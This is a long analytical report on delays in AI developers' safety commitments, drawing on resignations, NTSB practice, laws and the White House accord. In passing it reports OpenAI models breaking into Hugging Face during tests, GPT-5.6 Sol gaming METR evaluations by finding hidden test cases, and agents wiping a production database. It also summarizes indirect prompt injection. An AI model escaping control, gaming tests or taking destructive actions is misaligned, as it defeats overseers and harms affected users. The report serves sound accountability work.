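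Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with much of this. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was giving his personal view rather than the company's.

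David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures were growing as its systems became more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he said he had not fought for change from inside because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes."

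OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security in its research and testing, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Its spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The statement addresses the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but not Robinson's complaint that staff had too little time.

Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt, because he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). His forecast could still be wrong. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or specific decisions. This is a serious gap for judging delay, because his statement doesn't identify a measure that was late.

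Robinson is a better witness on this question. He took part in the work whose pace he described, and he led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay. He therefore knew what the company had promised. He also had some reason to blame the culture, since he shared responsibility for the reports. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted attention but is little evidence of whether he was right.

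People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and neither are those who stay, many of whom have equity to lose. Statements by current employees reduce this bias a little. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace is common inside the companies, but not evidence of why a particular safeguard was late.

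### Missed warnings and moving standards

The main evidence for the missed-warnings explanation comes from OpenAI, where different staff saw signs of trouble three times over the summer before the Hugging Face break-in. Robinson's essay adds another episode. According to the Chinese account, OpenAI tightened its protections after the break-in, but they soon failed again. Monitoring raised an alarm, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's August rule was in force and covered this alarm, staff took about two hours longer than the 30 minutes the rule allows.

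Missed warnings are a weak general explanation, though, because these companies publish warnings about their own products, and some of their senior staff estimate the probability of human extinction. Turner's model can explain why a responder misjudged one alert, but it does little to explain why a company that had described a hazard in its own framework left the remedy unfinished.

Vaughan's normalization of deviance can occur even when people know about the fault. xAI's handling of its honesty limit fits best, because the company exceeded the limit and later dropped it. Anthropic's changes fit less well, because Anthropic mostly argued that its rules were impractical or that rivals would not follow them, whereas NASA relied on the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far. Anthropic published its changes, but NASA also recorded its waivers, so openness does not distinguish the two cases.

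### Rehberger's argument about AI agents

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. He starts from the fact that language models don't reliably follow their instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a web page or email that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). Software should therefore treat the model's output as untrusted, and check permissions after the model produces it and before anything acts on it.

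Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let agents act without such checks. Usually nothing bad happens, so they decide that "it worked last time" and relax human supervision. Agents have already wiped a production database and formatted hard drives by mistake. According to daily.dev's summary, he also points out that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge weaknesses of this kind and still release the products. The programmer Simon Willison endorsed the essay and, in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), wondered whether anyone would care before an attack did enough economic harm to make headlines.

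As with the O-rings, people take a run of good luck as evidence of safety. But Vaughan's term requires a standard that the organization had accepted, and Rehberger's standard comes from security engineering. He shows that companies acknowledge the hazard, but not that any of them promised to check every agent's output and then relaxed the promise. In the terms used for the railroads, his example is an acknowledged hazard without an agreed measure.

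His case would be stronger if a company had required human approval for risky actions and loosened the requirement after months without trouble. OpenAI came close to this on October 30, 2026, when it gave some customers the option of having a model approve or deny an agent's requests to use tools, according to its *Changelog*. This is a weak control by Rehberger's rule, because the check is itself a model's output. OpenAI could answer that the feature is optional and that a model may catch more dangerous requests than a tired person clicking "approve." Nobody can settle this without figures on how many dangerous requests models and people each let through.

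The Hugging Face break-in does not settle the question either. OpenAI's models got out while working on their assigned tasks, and no attacker had planted instructions for them.

### Too much work, or promises on paper

OpenAI's management supplied some of the best evidence of overload. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training models faster and release cycles had shortened. Robinson's "sprinting" describes how staff experienced the same pressure. Both accounts roughly match what the overload model predicts.

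But OpenAI sets its own launch dates, and it is not short of money. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for unintended activity by its agents, so it could have paid for more monitoring before the incident. People with safety experience may be harder to find. Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

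Chen's memo announced a reorganization that put safety and research under one vice president, who reports to him. He said it would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, The Next Web reports. That could reduce last-minute work, but it also leaves safety staff reporting to the person in charge of research, a weakness similar to the one investigators found at NASA after the Columbia disaster.

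Decoupling fits individual promises better than whole companies. The worst example may be OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its superalignment team. OpenAI promised 20 percent, but Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If both figures refer to the same total, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI promised.

Gallagher sees a different gap at Anthropic. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law. The framework sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic may well do more than the legal document requires, which distinguishes this from ordinary decoupling, but it could later do less without violating the document that the law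 enforces.

The strongest evidence against decoupling is a company following its policy to its own disadvantage, because a policy that existed only on paper would not stop a launch. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

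### Competition

In July 2024, two policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would drop safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient," because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate rules that reduced returns. The prediction, which Gallagher quotes, came 19 months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so it deserves more weight than an explanation found afterward. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later gave much the same reason, telling *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

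The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes a trap in which everyone appears to believe in the risk, but each company thinks that stopping would hand the lead to someone less careful. The employees' letter fits this explanation, since people who could simply stop would have less need to ask a government for help.

Yet the leading companies all face the same competition and have behaved differently. xAI missed the Seoul deadline that its main rivals met, although finishing a short document on time would barely have slowed it down. Competition better explains delays to measures that take a lot of time or money, such as pausing or defending against foreign spies, though OpenAI has still shelved a launch and Anthropic has postponed a training run by at least six weeks.

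Competition is also a convenient explanation for companies to give, because it lets each one blame its rivals for its own choices. An assessor should ask what the company did about safety measures that would not have slowed it down.

### Tests that cannot settle the question

METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete without help. The model often reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding hidden test cases. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If a framework required new safeguards at 40 hours, for example, whether the model reached that threshold would depend on how METR counted the shortcuts.

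When the uncertainty is this large, a company can choose the convenient interpretation without lying. Karnofsky described pressure to find that models were below Anthropic's thresholds, which suggests how competition and weak tests can combine. Robinson, too, called the industry's measures of how well AI matches human values "coarse."

Poor tests cannot excuse every delay, because companies did not need better tests to publish a framework, hand over computing power or monitor a hacking experiment. Even when a safeguard depends on measuring a danger, a company can apply the safeguard until it can rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with its third safety level in 2025.

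Some rules turn out to be wrong, and the case for honest revision is strongest when a company has tried a rule and reported the result, as Anthropic did with routine checks of its training data. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to settle the best standards now. The same reasoning could justify companies in revising their own standards. But it supports tightening rules as much as loosening them, and Anthropic's most important revisions loosened burdensome obligations that were getting closer to taking effect. Difficulty and competition explain those revisions better than new evidence about the danger does.

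### Where older industries are a poor guide

NASA's engineers could compare a damaged O-ring with a design that allowed no damage. AI developers have few such settled standards, so accusations of delay tend to become arguments about wording, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such an argument before the model is released.

There is also no accident rate for AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over AI, and estimates of these risks are useful only if they are made before the events happen. American regulators could estimate the benefits of positive train control because trains had been crashing for well over a century. British ministers showed that automatic train protection cost more than it was worth. Without a comparable record, a developer can't show this about a safeguard, and critics usually can't count the harm done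 by leaving it out.

AI companies are less unusual in writing their own thresholds, since NASA and Amoco also wrote the standards they departed from. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also has limits, given TEPCO's record at Fukushima. But older industries usually have regulators and accident investigators who can obtain records the company would rather keep private.

The booster joint changed little from flight to flight, but a new AI model may have abilities the last one lacked, so a good record with earlier models is weak evidence about the next. However, software is quicker to fix than a railroad. OpenAI had monitoring in place for Astra's work with tools at its launch, within weeks of adopting the new rule, while American railroads took 12 years to install positive train control.

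### Six months, counted in releases

With release cycles this short, the number of days overdue can understate a delay. If a safeguard for OpenAI's general-purpose models were due on June 1, 2026 and arrived on December 1, it would be 183 days late. The table lists the models that OpenAI's *Changelog* records between June and early November, excluding specialized ones for images, speech, biology and hacking.

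| Release date in 2026 | Models | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | n/a |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |

That makes five release dates and eight models. GPT-6.2 followed in November, so the delay would have covered at least six release dates:

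183 days ÷ 6 release dates = about one release every 30 days

On each of those dates, OpenAI would have released something without the safeguard. The delay could also have lasted for much of a model's useful life. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI gave notice on November 23, 137 days after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, that it would retire them.

The count depends heavily on which models one includes. Of the eight in the table, only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were clearly new flagships. OpenAI reported on GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the Astra system card, which suggests that it saw the model as a variant. The start date also matters, since a 22-day delay, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, would have missed no releases if it began on July 10 and two if it began on September 8.

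Counting releases also leaves out models that only the company's staff use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a delay in adding a safeguard for those tests could have been dangerous even if the company released no models in that time. An assessor should record how many days the delay lasted, and any releases and risky internal work that went ahead during it.

### Measures that arrived on time

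AI companies can fairly object that watchdogs collect broken promises and ignore the ones companies keep. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists reports for many of its autumn releases, including minor ones. When Astra launched, OpenAI was monitoring all of the model's tool use for outside customers, at what it called "significant compute cost." In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That result is better evidence than a published policy because it measures the hazard directly.

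Estimating how often companies keep their promises requires listing every dated promise before knowing which ones they kept. Anthropic's Roadmap is a small step toward this. Of seven goals with results by October 19, 2026, Anthropic reached five, or 71 percent, more or less on schedule. It moved the date of one and fell short on the other. Anthropic chose those goals and graded itself, so the figure can't be applied to other companies, or even to Anthropic's harder promises.

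A promise kept on time should also count for more when the company gave up more to keep it. Publishing a system card takes fairly little work for a company that has already run the tests. Monitoring every customer's agents uses computing power that OpenAI could otherwise sell, and by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company gave up a launch while its rivals kept working.

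## What shortens the delay

Outsiders can press an organization to finish a safety measure by publishing its progress, requiring it to respond by a fixed date, or punishing lateness. The organization can also give its own staff the authority to stop work. Older industries have tried all four methods, with mixed results.

### Publishing the status of each recommendation

The NTSB follows each of its recommendations until it closes the file, which "usually takes several years," according to its *Safety Recommendations*. Its public database shows what the agency recommended, to whom, and whether it is satisfied with the response.

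The NTSB cannot compel anyone to act, but recipients accept most of what it recommends. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate at 80.5 percent in 1988 and 82.2 percent in 2008, with little change in between. Tracking the recommendations may have helped, but there is no untracked group for comparison. The rate also doesn't measure how long recipients took.

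A high acceptance rate among closed recommendations can coexist with a large backlog of open ones. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency closed 113 recommendations that year with an acceptable result and 12 with an unacceptable one, a success rate of 90 percent. But at the end of the year, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable.

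| Recipient | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Still open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other parts of the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 14 |
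| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

A rate calculated from closed files leaves out the slowest cases. The backlog doesn't measure delay exactly either, because it includes open disagreements.

Extra publicity has not reliably shortened the delay. The NTSB used to publicize its priorities in a "Most Wanted List." About a year into the 2021–2022 list, it had closed eight of the recommendations, or about 5 percent, and some 167 were still open, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB*. However, the list probably contained some of the hardest cases.

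The NTSB also relies on what recipients tell it. Under its definitions, it closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient's response indicates that the work is complete. In March 2025, for example, the federal pipeline regulator carried out a recommendation by issuing a bulletin that encouraged companies to adopt safety management systems. The NTSB had asked only for a bulletin, so judging whether pipelines are safer still requires finding out how many companies adopted the systems.

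Investigators sometimes get faster results by raising a problem before they finish their report. After a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, on October 1, 2024, investigators could not determine why the operator had been speeding because the streetcar had no video recorder. They pressed the transit authority to install recorders, and it began fitting them to all its streetcars on April 15, 2025, six and a half months after the derailment.

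### Replies, deadlines and the power to stop work

A duty to reply makes a request harder to ignore. US law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing, with either a timetable or reasons for refusing. But 186 of the 197 open recommendations in the table went to the secretary's own department, so a reply often doesn't lead to an acceptable result. In Britain, Eric Pickles answered the Lakanal House coroner within about two months and promised new fire guidance, which was still unpublished when Grenfell Tower burned four years later. Outsiders could at least see from his reply when he had agreed to the guidance and roughly when it was due.

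Legal deadlines are stronger. American railroads finished installing positive train control only after Congress required it, though Congress postponed the deadline when most of them were about to miss it. An extension may be the only practical choice when a whole industry is late, since shutting down every railroad would strand passengers. But companies that expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

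Deadlines also fail when nobody faces consequences for missing them. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that federal agencies had missed dates the administration had set for their work on AI, including the Commerce Department's deadline for publishing an evaluation of state AI laws.

The power to stop work matters most when a danger is immediate and the permanent remedy isn't ready. It has little effect if someone who wants the work to continue can overrule it. Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch, but their managers reversed the company's position, and the NASA manager who imposed a launch constraint on the booster joint waived it six times. People who can stop work may also choose not to, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.

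Staff who can't stop the work can at least report problems with it. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy that protects employees from retaliation for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation.

### The laws that now apply to AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Fines depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. Gallagher thinks fines of this size do little to deter a company like OpenAI, whose value she put at $730 billion.

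The law is also narrow. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and its author, Scott Wiener, considers that omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California was also not fully ready to enforce the law. The month after it took effect, Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability program, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026).

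On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in and similar incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public, broke its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

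No court has ruled on these claims, but one of them could change how an assessor classifies the missing monitoring of OpenAI's hacking tests. Bonta says OpenAI had assured the public that such tests took place under constant oversight. If he can produce a clear statement of this from before July 2026, it would show that OpenAI had promised the monitoring and failed to provide it.

The case also shows how hard it is to get records. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta says that by mid-November OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

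New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the agreed version was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires makers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to comply with the act. As adopted in 2024, the act did not let the European Commission fine developers until August 2, 2026, and it gave them until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market into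 compliance.

| Rules | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
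| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31, 2026 | None, because it is voluntary |

The European penalty is by far the largest for a big company. Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### The White House accord

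Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

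The accord originally had no deadlines, so for two months nobody could have called a company late. The White House published deadlines on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table suggests what an outsider could ask to see.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it and which models it monitors |
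| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the scope of the contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dates |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, and a test of whether staff follow them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | The date of the meeting and what the committee found |

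None of these commitments was due by December 6, 2026, when Stan's article appeared. The dates are an improvement, but most of the commitments are only to start something. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor has examined any models, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is weaker still, because it is only to aim to hold a meeting, and a company could arguably keep it without holding one.

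How much audits help will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Under Responsible Care, outside certification had no detectable effect on average emissions, possibly because certifiers looked more at management systems than at pollution. An AI auditor who only confirms that a company has standards in writing could miss a hacking test that nobody is monitoring.

### Assessors inside the companies

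Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some outsiders access. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

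OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors could fill the largest gap in the public record by showing whether measures work in practice. An assessor with an employee's access might be able to check whether monitoring covers every test, which outsiders can't learn from a system card. Because METR works at both companies, it can also compare them, as far as confidentiality allows.

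METR is a nonprofit without legal authority over anyone, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Redactions can also leave the public dependent on the assessors' judgment, as happened when Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR's reviewers had found most informative in October. Companies have real secrets to protect, but they rarely need to hide the date a safeguard started working. The assessors could publish a list of each company's commitments with due dates and completion dates, much as the NTSB does for its recommendations.

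### Whether binding promises become smaller promises

If a law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, their safest response is to write fewer rules. Gallagher thinks Anthropic did this with its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it wrote for SB 53 and which contains no binding safeguards. She wants independent checks but argues that auditing alone won't solve the problem, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it had complied. The accord's auditors will have the same problem if they check companies only against standards the companies wrote themselves.

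The timing supports Gallagher, since Anthropic published the document just before the law took effect. But it is less clear that SB 53 reduced the public's protection. Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company kept outside the law, and Anthropic still dropped the commitment in February 2026. Without SB 53, Anthropic might have had a single, more detailed policy, but it could have weakened that one too.

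The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 on other grounds. The law lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, so that governments can check the claims and write better rules later. On this view, even a thin framework is useful because legislators can see what a company was unwilling to promise. This is a reasonable way to begin, as long as somebody uses the information. The report says California still needs stronger outside assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents.

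Gallagher and her critics agree more than it first appears. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, doubts that lawmakers can settle technical standards yet. Gallagher thinks he is probably right about that, but she doesn't want the companies to write the standards either. She prefers the American accounting model, in which an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. A similar body for AI could set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and companies could still promise more.

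The design of the penalties also matters. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. If it had been fined $1 million for the delay it disclosed, the next company would have a reason to hide its own delays or to promise tests only once a year. Because SB 53 ties fines to severity, California could impose a small fine for a short delay that a company reports itself and a much larger one for a delay that it hides.

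### A commitment that outsiders can check

Anthropic's October 2024 description of its future security plans included the item "Conduct regular audits of cloud environments and promptly remediate any identified gaps." Anthropic called the plans non-binding, so the item is an example of wording and not evidence of a broken promise. Nobody could show that this work was late, because "regular" and "promptly" set no dates. The item also doesn't say who is responsible or which systems count.

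The table turns it into a commitment that an outsider could check. All the details are invented.

| Part | Question it answers | Rewritten commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for it? | The head of security, by name |
| Date | When is it due? | An audit by March 31, 2027 and every three months after that; critical gaps closed within 7 days of discovery, others within 30 |
| Scope | Where does it apply? | Every cloud account that stores model weights or can reach them, including accounts used for research and testing |
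| Evidence of completion | How will outsiders know? | An outside auditor retests each gap, and the company publishes how many it found, closed on time and closed late |
| Consequence if missed | What happens then? | An account with an overdue critical gap loses access to model weights until the auditor confirms the repair |

Suppose the auditor finds a critical gap on April 10 and the company closes it on April 29. The deadline was April 17, so:

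implementation lag = 7 days allowed + 12 days overrun = 19 days

The account should have had no access to the weights during those 12 days. If the access logs show that it had none, the company was late but still protected the people who depend on the safeguard. If the account stayed connected, the company broke the more important part of its promise, even though it eventually fixed the gap.

A company could evade this commitment by calling a serious gap minor, so the auditor should decide which gaps are critical. Publishing the totals would not help thieves much, although describing each gap would. The company should be able to change the commitment if it proves impractical, as long as it announces the change and the reason before the due date and keeps the old wording online.

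The consequence has to be one the company will accept. Carrying out Anthropic's pause commitment would have hurt the company so much that Williams and Freund doubted it would ever have done so. Disconnecting one account wouldn't threaten the business, but it would annoy the researchers who use it, giving them a reason to want the gap closed.

Some safeguards can't have a calendar date because they depend on what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise to add a safeguard within 14 days of a test that fails to rule out a dangerous ability. That commitment also needs a date for the test, because a late test postpones the safeguard.
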